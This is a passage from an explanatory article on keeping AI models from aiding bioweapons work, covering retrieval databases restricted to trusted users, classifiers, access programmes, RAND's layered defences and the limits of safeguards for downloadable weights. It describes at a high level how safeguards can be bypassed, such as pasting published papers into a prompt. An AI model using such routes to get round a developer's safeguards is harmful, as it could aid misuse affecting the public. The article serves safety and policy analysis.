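A developer that hosts its own model can benefit from a filtered model's ability to read supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues propose filtering a sensitive subject out of the training data and keeping the material in a separate database, which the model can search only when it is working for a user the developer trusts. A vaccine researcher could then use the material, while the same model would have no access to it when answering an anonymous user.

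This arrangement keeps the sensitive text out of the weights, and the developer can correct it or withdraw someone's access without retraining the model. But the model must be able to understand documents on the sensitive subject well. RMU or circuit breaking could prevent this and make the database useless, so a developer would have to leave such protections out of the version that trusted users receive.

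The database protects only what users can't find elsewhere. If a published paper contains the same information, an untrusted user can paste it into the prompt, and the developer has to rely on classifiers again. Trusted users can also misuse the material or pass it on. Strict checks on whom to trust may exclude legitimate researchers who lack a well-known employer.

Developers already run access programmes for biology, though these control access to models rather than to a database. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access to the company's life sciences model for eligible university laboratories. Later that month, the British Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* announced a new research organisation with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. According to the text of the announcement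 in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory trusted access to their models, and Google DeepMind will look to do the same.

The research organisation RAND does not expect access controls to be enough on their own. RAND recommends combining them with screening of the materials needed for a weapon, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Screening materials can work even when a model has given harmful advice, because the user still has to obtain physical supplies.

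### Models that anyone can download

Classifiers and access controls both depend on the developer hosting the model. Requests to a hosted model pass through the developer's computers, where the developer can check the prompt, the answer and the user's identity. When users download the weights and run the model themselves, the developer can't make these checks or control whether a classifier is used. The developer can keep its database private, but it can't stop users from supplying another copy of the same information.

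A developer can't undo the release of a downloadable model. It may publish a safer version, but copies of the old one remain in use. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that downloadable models tend to be only six to twelve months behind the best hosted ones. If that continues, an ability that developers now guard with classifiers could soon be available in a downloadable model that lacks them.

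Filtering still has an effect after someone downloads the model. But if good public texts cover the subject, a user can put them in the prompt, and how well filtering protects against this depends mostly on how much skill the user needs to apply the model's answers. A developer considering releasing the weights should therefore test the filtered model with those texts in its prompt.
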